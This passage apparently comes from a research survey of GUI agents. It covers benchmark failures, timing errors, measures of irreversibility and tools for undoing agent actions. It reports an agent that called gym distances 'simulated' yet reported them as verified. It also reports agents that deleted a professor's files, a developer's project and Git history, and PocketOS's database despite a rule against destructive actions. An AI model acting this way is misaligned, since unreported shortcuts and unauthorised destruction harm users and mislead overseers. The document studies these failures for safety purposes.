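Evidence against the error was present in 72% of runs, but agents usually ignored it. In nearly half of those runs, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to check a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

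Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error and letting it try again would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions again.

These figures are tentative. Nobody has measured how well the language model that annotated the runs agrees with human annotators using the same protocol, and nobody reran the agents from a restored state. Few of the runs involve a graphical interface, and none changed an outside system. Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in one source collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

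In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B, a GUI model, had failed. They used a language model to find where each run went off track, returned the machine to the step before, and let the agent try again. For the same number of retries, the agent succeeded more often from there than from the start of the task. The advantage was largest with few retries and shrank as the number grew.

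This is similar to the previous section's test for a cascade, except that the agent chose its own next action instead of receiving the correct one. Many of these failures depended on a step that the agent could get right on another attempt. But starting from other earlier points also worked better than a full restart, so part of the benefit probably came from not having to repeat good work.

Bang and colleagues pushed agents off course from successful runs and let them continue. An agent recovered if it got back to a state from which replaying the rest of the successful run would still complete the task. Agents rarely did this without special instructions, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when they were given an explicit instruction to return and a picture of the earlier screen.

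Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on OSWorld tasks. The two results need not conflict, because Bang and colleagues set a much stricter test. They required agents to return to a particular earlier state, and an agent can fix a mistake or finish by another route without doing that.

### Newer models on longer tasks

OSWorld-Pro measures how far newer agents get before they fail. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (a different team from the study of 95 runs) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge which subgoals each agent completed. The model's final verdicts matched human labels for 94.1% of subgoals.

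A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible. One group of the benchmark's tasks uses less common applications, another uses at least four applications together, and the third uses unfamiliar versions of the Linux desktop. The percentages below are the shares of tasks completed, and the last three columns are averages per task.

| Model | All tasks | Less common apps | Four or more apps | Unfamiliar desktops | Steps | Output tokens | Cost |
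|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% | 67.1 | 67,070 | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 68.4% | 98.8 | 30,886 | $4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 60.8% | 108.7 | 40,805 | $2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% | 76.0 | 23,493 | $3.36 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
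| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 70.8% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 64.6% | 54.9 | 43,778 | $4.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 65.8% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 71.7 | 18,967 | $2.81 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% | 75.0 | 26,940 | $0.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% | 42.2 | 125,871 | $5.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% | 48.5 | 15,178 | $0.15 |
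| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% | 201.3 | 36,952 | $1.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.7% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 1.3% | 127.2 | 42,316 | $0.68 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.2% | 20.5% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 31.5 | 7,076 | $0.16 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 85.6% of feasible subgoals. If subgoals failed independently, an agent with that rate would finish only about a quarter of tasks with nine subgoals. Opus 5 finished three-quarters of them, so its failures must be concentrated in relatively few tasks. Early failures that block everything after them would produce this pattern, although some tasks may also be hard throughout.

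The same figures give a rough idea of how early the failing runs got stuck. In the tasks that Opus 5 failed, about 59% of the subgoals remained incomplete on average. GPT-5.6-Sol finished almost as many tasks but completed 93.1% of subgoals overall, so only about 27% remained incomplete in the tasks it failed. These estimates assume that tasks have similar numbers of subgoals and that subgoals the agent never reached count as incomplete. Getting stuck early therefore fits Opus 5's failures much better than those of GPT-5.6-Sol, which often completed most of the subgoals in the tasks it failed.

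Some models also spend many steps on a subgoal after it has gone wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 9.9 steps on subgoals it completed and 28.7 on feasible ones it never completed. MiniMax M3 averaged 21.2 and 64.3. On impossible subgoals, Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8 steps, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5. But Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions in a run where it completed every subgoal.

OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, and its runs seem less likely to go wrong early. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which a script (sometimes with help from a language model) scores from the final state of the machine. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports these results with a limit of 500 steps. In batched runs, the agent could issue several actions before looking at the screen again.

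| Model | Tasks completed | Average credit | Cost per task | Actions per task | Output tokens per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 | 481.8 | 224,000 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 | 597.1 | 150,000 | 160.7 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 | 149.8 | 37,100 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.1 | 190.5 | 259,500 | 190.5 |
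| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 | 318.4 | 150,500 | 318.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 | 253.3 | 185,900 | 253.3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.4 | 326.7 | 70,800 | 326.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.6 | 179.3 | 63,000 | 179.3 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.8 | 173.5 | 28,900 | 173.5 |

On the tasks it failed, the best configuration still earned about 43% of the credit on average. Its typical failure was partly correct work with something missing or wrong. If early errors usually ruined the whole task, failing runs would earn very little credit.

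Agents complete a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would independent errors, or long tasks being more difficult. Length also doesn't fully explain the failures, since agents earned less than 30% of the credit on average on 44.4% of the tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes.

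XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that agents lost track of instructions, missed new information, forgot details they had gathered, and submitted work without checking it. Agents also had trouble with specialised files such as engineering models. Less than 7% of their activity went to recovering from mistakes.

In one purchasing task, a chat message changes an earlier rule while the agent is working, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. An agent can decide correctly near the start and then fail because it doesn't revise that decision, so calling the failure an "early error" can be misleading. Trying out the whole plan in advance wouldn't help unless the trial included messages that hadn't arrived yet.

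### Is grounding still the main source of errors?

Failure studies give mixed evidence on whether clicking in the right place is the main bottleneck for GUI agents, partly because they count different things. An earlier result, in which a separate grounding model raised o3's OSWorld score by 28 percentage points, had suggested that it was.

Grounding failure is the most common label in GUI-RobustEval, with 105 errors, or about a third of the total if there are 304. But the benchmark draws on older agents, including several small open models and o3 without a grounding model.

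In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label failures by GPT-5.4-mini. On OSWorld, 82.6% of failures included a misunderstanding of the task or plan, 73.1% a misreading of the screen, 67.1% a failure to find an operation hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut, and 27.5% a grounding error. A failure could have several labels, so these figures don't show which error came first or contributed most.

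The ranking was very different on WebForge, a benchmark of web tasks, where grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of failures and hidden operations caused trouble in only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues think this is because web pages pack many small targets close together but usually keep their controls in view. They tested only 50 WebForge tasks, but the contrast is large enough to make any single figure for GUI agents as a group suspect.

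OSWorld-Pro suggests that strong models now click well. Clicks by Claude Opus 4.8 advanced the current subgoal 92.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for MiniMax M3, which often missed basic targets such as a window's close button. Dragging is harder. Drags and other pointer movements made progress 74.3% of the time for Opus 4.8 and 44.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates measure progress rather than accuracy, so an accurately placed click on the wrong button counts as a failure.

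For the strongest agents on desktop tasks, planning and keeping track of information now look like bigger problems than grounding. Grounding is still a serious weakness for some open models, on crowded web pages and in dragging. Grounding errors may be more common than failure studies suggest, because those studies miss errors that agents repair. In GUI-RobustEval, agents completed 35.2% of cases with a grounding failure but 12.7% of cases where they had worked on the wrong data.

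### When the screen changes before the click lands

Sometimes both the plan and the coordinates are right for the screenshot, but the screen changes before the click arrives. Suppose the shop's order list updates automatically and puts the newest order first. The agent finds order 1043 in a screenshot. While it is deciding, a new order comes in and pushes every row down by one. The click then misses order 1043 and opens order 1044, which had been one row above it.

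The screen can change after an agent takes a screenshot but before it acts. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action on an Ubuntu desktop, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. Across 10 OSWorld tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The sample is small and covers only one model and one machine, but even the shortest delay is long enough for a list to refresh or a pop-up to appear.

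*OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that model calls for planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of the total time for the GUI agent S2 and similar systems. These calls also became slower as a task went on, so the risk of acting on an outdated screenshot probably grows during a long run.

Chen and Wang (2026) built five tasks for *One Step, Four Clocks* and distinguish four failures: the agent misses a change, ignores a newer screenshot that is already available, chooses an action that becomes wrong before it is carried out, or acts too late. One agent with separate planning and grounding models succeeded 96% of the time when it saw a changing screen but its chance to respond stayed open. Its success rate fell to 29% when the task moved on without it.

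Updating a delayed action before it runs can also prevent errors. In one task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. Qwen3.8-27B always missed at the higher speeds because it aimed at the balloon's original position. When Chen and Wang updated the pending click to the balloon's latest position, it hit every time, with no change in the model's response time. The same correction raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 0% to 69% across three tasks.

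Chen and Wang designed these tasks to expose timing failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary work. Only 6 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 involve a continuously changing screen. In one of them, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel site, and agents click where its close button used to be.

Failure studies probably undercount timing errors. Neither Bu and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues have a category for them, so an annotator could easily mistake a late click for a grounding error. Bu and colleagues also turned off notifications and automatic updates so that they could replay runs reliably, which removes some of the events that cause timing errors.

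A screenshot can also come too soon after an action. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that several changes may happen between two screenshots, and that a saved file and an unsaved one may look almost identical. In one shopping task that Bu and colleagues recorded, the agent mistook a page that hadn't finished loading for the wrong page and went back twice, wasting a few steps. An agent that clicks "Submit refund" and still sees the old page might decide the click had failed and submit the refund again.

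## What makes an action irreversible

The argument about lookahead assumes that actions in a graphical interface often can't be undone, so it matters which ones count as irreversible.

An action is irreversible for an agent if no sequence of the agent's available actions can restore the earlier state in time and with acceptable effort and expense. For example, a deletion can be irreversible for an agent that can't open the backup, even if an administrator could use that backup to restore the data.

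An agent may be too slow to undo an action within the time limit. If a mail program shows an "Undo" button for five seconds after each message is sent, a person can easily click it, but Xu's agent, with its average delay of 6.51 seconds, would often miss it.

An action can be irreversible without being harmful. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that breaks a vase in its way with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither robot can undo the breakage, but the omelette requires it. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to refund order 1043, that refund is as hard to take back as mistakenly refunding order 1034.

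### Formal measures

Researchers in classical planning call an action reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state before it, according to the short history that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) give in *POLAR*. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ within $K$ steps as

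$\phi_K(s,a) = \sup_\pi \, p_\pi(s \in \tau_{t+1:t+K+1} \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)$

Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and $\tau$ is the series of states that follow the action. The formula gives the best chance, over all policies, of getting back to state $s$ within $K$ steps. If the agent can recall an email only while the recipient hasn't opened it, and it is still unopened 30% of the time, the degree is 0.3. If nothing happens by chance, the degree is always 0 or 1.

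Whether an action counts as irreversible can depend on $K$, the number of moves allowed for undoing it. Grinsztajn and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The player can undo a seemingly final push against a wall in 17 moves by walking around the box and pushing it from other sides. The push is therefore irreversible if $K$ is 10 but reversible if $K$ is 20.

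Krakovna and colleagues use a related measure, reachability, which lowers the score gradually for longer returns:

$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$

$N$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. When $\gamma$ is 1, $R$ is the chance of ever reaching $y$. When $\gamma$ is 0.95, $R$ is 0.95 for a state one step away, 0.42 for a state 17 steps away, and 0 for a state the agent can never reach.

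Neither measure reflects how much damage an irreversible action does. Wrongly refunding $5 and wrongly refunding $5,000 both score 0 if the money is gone, just as breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over every possible state:

$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\left(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\right)$

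In a small game where an agent has to move a box, both available pushes are strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. Pushing the box into a corner gets a larger penalty than pushing it along the wall because it rules out many more future positions. Nobody could list all the states of a real computer, and a count of lost states wouldn't track money or privacy very well anyway, so a GUI agent needs a separate estimate of how serious a mistake would be.

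### Restoring the old state can destroy new work

The definition so far is flawed because it requires a return to the earlier state. Other people may have changed things in the meantime, and returning to that state would wipe out their changes.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a version of this problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. An agent that loses points whenever the starting state becomes unreachable takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer eating it. They suggest comparing the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Likewise, undoing an action should produce the state that would exist now if the agent hadn't acted.

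Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and then one of three procedures tried to remove the agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file, which worked if only the agent had edited it but always erased any work by the second writer. The second restored the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the file alone. The third merged the versions, which removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when they were in separate paragraphs, but it aborted when both had changed the same line.

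An undo command that comes late can also remove someone else's work. Programmers use Git to save successive versions of a project, called commits. Waghmare and Sufi found that if another contributor had added a commit after the agent's, undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the two states would have passed.

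All these tests used small, artificial examples, with the edits made one after another. They show that the problem exists, but not how often an agent would run into it.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on how much of the state has to match. Strictly speaking, no action is fully reversible, because the clock has moved on and the server has logged the visit, so in practice somebody has to decide which differences count. For Git, Waghmare and Sufi compared the files, the current version, the changes waiting for the next commit and the markers of an unfinished merge, but left out Git's internal history of past positions. Undoing an ordinary commit restored everything they compared, but undoing one made during an unfinished merge lost the merge markers.

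### Learning reversibility from experience

Software has too many controls for it to be practical to list by hand which actions are reversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate reversibility from recorded runs. The network receives two observations from the same run in random order and predicts which came first. If a vase is always whole in the earlier observation and broken in the later one, the order is easy to predict, and the change is probably irreversible. If two screens appear in either order, the agent can evidently move between them in both directions.

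To score an action, the method takes the state it leads to and estimates the chance that the original state comes after it. Call this estimate $\bar\phi_\pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the runs. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a)$

where $\phi_\pi$ is the chance that this particular agent gets back to $s$. A true score close to 0 therefore means that the agent rarely goes back. A higher score guarantees nothing, so the method can miss irreversible actions.

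It can also raise false alarms, because an agent that never goes back may still be able to. If a refund agent always goes from the order page to the refund form and never presses "Back", the network will learn that the order is fixed. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent behaving somewhat randomly and changing as it learns. If the agent chooses every action with probability at least $\rho$ in every state, they show that

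$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^K \phi_K(s,a)$

This bound becomes very weak for long returns. With four possible moves, $\rho$ can't exceed 0.25. Proving that a Sokoban push can't be undone within 17 moves would therefore require a score below about 3 in 100 billion, and no trained network is that precise.

The method worked much better in practice than the bound suggests. In Sokoban, the network's estimates closely matched the true values, and an agent penalised for irreversible moves learned to solve all 1,000 levels in the test set. In another game, an agent had to cross a lawn without trampling the grass. Grinsztajn and colleagues blocked any action with an estimated reversibility below 0.2, and the agent learned the route without once stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent.

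The network in the lawn game had learned from an agent that wandered at random and trampled the grass. That does no real harm in a game, but a shop can't let an agent issue random refunds to find out which buttons are irreversible. Recordings of staff at work might provide some of the same information.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes an approach by Eysenbach and colleagues in which a second policy learns to return the environment to its starting state. If that policy's expected success drops sharply after an action, the action was probably irreversible. *Learning the Arrow of Time* itself uses a learned quantity that tends to rise as changes become harder to reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for comparing observations only within a fixed time window, which misses ways of undoing an action that take longer, and for using a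 single threshold that needs retuning for each new environment. Desktop software would probably make both problems worse, since undoing an action can take one click, as with closing a menu, or could take hundreds, as with rebuilding a deleted spreadsheet.

### Degrees of irreversibility

For a real office or shop, a rough ranking is more useful than an exact probability. Waghmare and Sufi sort AI agents' actions into five classes. R0 covers actions that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a page. The table matches the other four classes to degrees of irreversibility, with examples from the invented shop.

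| What it takes to undo the action | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Archiving an order, then clicking "Unarchive" | R1, restorable |
| Several steps | Overwriting a product description, then retyping it from a saved copy | R1, restorable |
| Someone else's help | Deleting a product that only an administrator can restore | R3, hard to recover |
| A further action that compensates without restoring | Refunding the wrong customer, then charging that customer again | R2, compensable |
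| Nothing can undo it or make up for it | Sending one customer's address to another, who reads it | R4, irreversible |

The table lists the classes out of numerical order because an agent may be able to compensate for an R2 action by itself, whereas recovering from an R3 action depends on someone else, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. Compensation can still leave a worse result. An administrator can restore a deleted product perfectly, but refunding a customer and then charging them again is confusing for them. If the shop doesn't have permission to charge the card again, the refund moves from R2 to R3.

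The idea of compensation comes from databases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones, each with an operation that can compensate for its effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. Some effects have no compensating operation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a sent email as its example.

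Kang and colleagues turn similar categories into a score from 0 to 1, for agents that call software functions. An exact inverse keeps the full weight a human expert gave it. Compensation loses part of its weight for whatever it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee. An action that permanently uses something up, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its worst step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a 0. The score depends on the expert's table being right, because the system doesn't run the undo steps to check that they work.

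People may not agree on such a table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 software functions with help from AI, then Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only half of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others marked the function as harder to reverse. The sample included all 31 functions classed as restorable in the draft, but Sufi gave that class to only two functions in the whole sample. Many disagreements were about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the change.

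The draft also puts 62% of the functions in R0 and 21% in R4, which gives a very rough idea of how common irreversible actions are. But it counts each function once, however often agents use it, and usually classifies it by the worst thing it can do. An agent takes many harmless steps for each email it sends, so the share of irreversible steps in a typical run is probably much lower. In the refund run, two of the twelve steps are irreversible.

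### Hard cases

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Everyday actions often fail one of these requirements in ways their names don't suggest.

Someone who knows the password can easily undo a logout. But an agent that started in a browser where the user had already logged in may not have the password, so logging out can end its task. If the site also sends a code to the user's phone, only the user can restore access. Logging back in may still not bring back an unsaved form or the contents of a guest's basket.

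Marking one email as read takes one click to reverse. "Mark all as read" is harder to reverse because it requires knowing which messages were unread. If 37 of 400 messages were unread and the agent didn't record which ones, it can't tell which messages to mark as unread, even though each still has a button for it. Opening a message can also send a read receipt, and marking the message as unread doesn't recall the receipt.

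Overwriting a file that has version history is usually safe, unless the service deletes old versions before anyone notices the mistake, the agent can't open the history, or a colleague has edited the file since. Overwriting also does more harm if someone has already acted on the wrong version. For example, restoring last week's price list doesn't cancel the orders that customers placed at the wrong prices.

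Submitting a form a second time may have no effect if the site recognises the duplicate. Otherwise, whether the agent can undo the duplicate depends on the form. The agent can delete a duplicate comment, can perhaps cancel a duplicate order until the warehouse ships it, and needs the recipient's cooperation to recover a duplicate payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, warns that agents can repeat side effects like these when they restart after an interruption. If an agent restores a memory saved before it pressed "Submit", that memory won't include the submission, so the agent may submit the form again.

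Closing a browser tab is even less predictable. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Text from a plain text box came back in Chromium 158 and Firefox 160, but not in Safari 18.5. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved every keystroke in the browser's local storage, the full draft came back in all three. They tested only two drafts per case, and the browsers ran under different conditions, so the results aren't a fair ranking of browsers. But an agent can't tell from the name "close tab" whether the action is reversible.

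An agent also needs a way to carry out the undo. Yang, Pu and colleagues built TaskVM, a system that labels a GUI agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and undoes the reversible ones with ordinary clicks. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports that TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in 4 of 6 trials, while two ordinary agents with the same underlying model did so in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5. This is a weak comparison of ability because the numbers are tiny and the ordinary agents had no built-in restore function, but it does suggest that it isn't enough for an action to be reversible in principle. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

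*PrecogUI* (2026), which describes another GUI agent, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: pressing "Back" or "Close", restarting a test task from the beginning, and restoring a saved copy of an emulator. It does not claim that any of these reverses effects outside the device.

### Can an agent recognise an irreversible action?

A web agent can't see the server's records, so it has to guess from the page whether a click will change them. This guess is especially important for the agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which explores alternative actions and backs out of poor ones. *WebOperator* divides the state of the web environment into temporary state, such as the current page's contents, the scroll position and the open tabs, and persistent state, such as server records, cookies and data that a site keeps in the browser.

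An action that changes only temporary state is "safe", and one that changes persistent state is "destructive". Following a link to another page is a special kind of safe action, because it replaces the temporary state but leaves the persistent state alone. (Dihan and colleagues have two further classes, for actions that end the search and for invalid ones such as clicking a disabled button.)

WebOperator tests for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it checks the type of action and the element involved. It treats clicking a button as potentially destructive unless the label suggests otherwise, such as "Back", "Search" or "Refresh". It also treats pressing Enter, which often submits a form, as potentially destructive. It treats scrolling, switching tabs and clicking links or other elements as safe.

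After each action, WebOperator checks the HTTP method of every request the browser sent to the server. GET requests read data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually create, change or remove it. If the action produced any of those four, WebOperator treats it as destructive and stops trying to return to earlier states.

The first test misses a "Log out" link because it treats links as safe, even though Dihan and colleagues themselves list logging out among the actions that permanently alter the environment. The test also wrongly flags a button that only expands a product description.

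The second test fails when a site uses the wrong HTTP method. By convention, GET requests should only fetch data, but sites don't have to follow this. An "unsubscribe" link in an email, for example, may remove the user from a mailing list through a GET request. Neither test would flag a "Log out" link that uses GET. Some sites also send searches by POST, so the second test would classify a search as destructive even though it changed nothing.

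The second test confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. Dihan and colleagues take this to mean that the first test is cautious but imprecise, which is probably right. But the second test also makes errors, so 37% isn't the true share of flagged actions that changed something. The figure also doesn't measure how many destructive actions the first test missed, which matters more because the second test can detect those only after the damage.

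Both tests check for changes to persistent state, not for irreversibility. Adding an item to a shopping basket changes the server's records, but one click removes it. Closing a tab changes only temporary state in WebOperator's scheme, yet it can permanently delete a half-written message, as Waghmare and Sufi found. If WebOperator treats a reversible action as destructive, it mostly just explores less, but if it treats an irreversible action as safe, it can cause the user real harm.

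### Three incidents from 2026

Three widely reported incidents show that whether an action can be undone depends heavily on where the backups are. Nobody has disclosed how the agent in the first incident reached the files, and the agents in the second and third acted mainly by running commands, not by clicking. The incidents are therefore evidence about irreversible actions, but not about how often GUI agents click the wrong thing.

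In November, the law professor William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that they came from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't touch. Baude could therefore reverse a deletion that the agent could not. If Dropbox had kept no old versions, he would have lost a year of work.

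The September incident is less certain, because it rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (2026) reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to change only a copy of the project. The reported cause was a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. A command aimed at the copy could therefore reach the original files.

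The agent reportedly also deleted the project's local Git history. Git would normally make such a deletion easy to undo, but a local history sits on the same disk as the files, so anything that can delete the files can usually delete the history too. Baude's version history survived because Dropbox stored it elsewhere.

In April, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took 9 seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Mallett quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that three months of reservations were "gone", but also reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, so Crane may have spoken before the recovery. Cross reports that the agent deleted the backups too, in which case another copy must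 have survived. Mallett also says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when it only supplied the model, so some caution is sensible with the other details.

Crane said the agent had ignored a rule against taking destructive or irreversible actions without permission. Asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". The deletion was irreversible for the agent, which had no way to restore the data, but not for PocketOS if the company did get its data back. Recovering the database still couldn't undo the outage, which left the rental businesses without their customer records and bookings.

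## Rollouts on a live website or desktop

Irreversible actions limit lookahead only when an agent has to perform an action to find out what it does. An agent can also look ahead by writing out a plan or predicting the plan's results, which doesn't change anything on the computer.

### Three ways to look ahead

The refund agent could write down all twelve steps before it clicks anything. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that plan this way from agents that choose one step at a time and from agents that search a tree of possible states. Writing a plan takes little compute and changes nothing on the site, but it doesn't test whether the steps will work. The plan "Open order 1043, then click Refund" would look the same if the shop had moved the Refund button into a menu, or if the grounding model were about to click one row too high.

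The agent could also predict what each step will do. It might correctly expect "Review refund" to open a summary and "Submit refund" to send money. Predictions are harmless too, but their accuracy depends on the model that makes them.

The agent could also carry out the steps and see what happens, which is a real rollout. This can reveal things nobody predicted, such as the missing button, because the evidence comes from the site itself. Savarese and colleagues must mean this kind of lookahead when they write that GUI environments lack it, since their own agent's judge already makes a weak kind of prediction when it chooses among proposals.

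### What a real rollout needs

A real rollout helps an agent choose a plan only under five conditions:

1. The agent can get back to the state it started from.
2. The trial has no effects outside itself.
3. The results still hold when the agent runs the chosen plan.
4. Something can score the outcome.
5. The agent can afford enough trials.

Chess and mathematics meet these conditions easily, but the refund doesn't.

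| Condition | Chess position | Mathematical derivation | Refund of order 1043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way back | Restore the stored position | Delete the new lines | Possible until step 9 |
| No outside effects | The trial moves exist only in memory | The trial lines exist only as text | Step 9 sends money and step 12 sends an email |
| Results still hold | The rules stay the same | A valid step stays valid | Staff, customers and updates can change the site |
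| Score | Win, loss or draw | Check the answer or the proof | The confirmation page looks much the same for the wrong order |
| Cost | A tiny fraction of a second per move | Computing time | Seconds per click, plus the price of any wrong refund |

Game programs have relied on these conditions for decades. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes early Go programs that judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and scoring the result as a win or a loss. Monte Carlo tree search, which grew out of this idea, traditionally assumes an exact and deterministic model of the game, according to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). A chess program can't be certain which move its opponent will choose, but the rules fix the list of legal replies, so the program can try them all.

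*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) notes that the pages, data, layouts and policies of live sites change between runs. Even a successful rollout can therefore be out of date by the time the agent runs the plan.

Search can help agents where the conditions do hold. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets a model return to earlier points in its work and branch off from them. In one test, the model answered research questions from a fixed collection of documents. Reading a document doesn't change it, so there was nothing to restore. The trained model answered 48.8% of questions correctly, compared with 41.5% for a version that kept its whole history in a single sequence. In a second test, on software bugs, the system restored a saved copy of the code at each return. It fixed 54.9% of the bugs, compared with 43.3% for a rival system trained from the same model. Some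 of the gain may come from cleaner input rather than search, because each branch leaves out the other branches' failed attempts.

### What trying things out costs

Suppose an agent considers three candidate actions at each of ten steps. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences, and running each of them from the start would take 590,490 actions. Many of the sequences share their opening steps. An agent that could save and restore every state for free would need only

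$3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}572$

actions. At the average pace of Xu's agent, 6.51 seconds per action, even the cheaper version would take almost a week.

Trying ten whole runs of ten steps each and keeping the best takes only 100 actions, or about 11 minutes at the same speed. The agent sees at most ten of the 59,049 sequences, which may be enough if the model proposes sensible ones.

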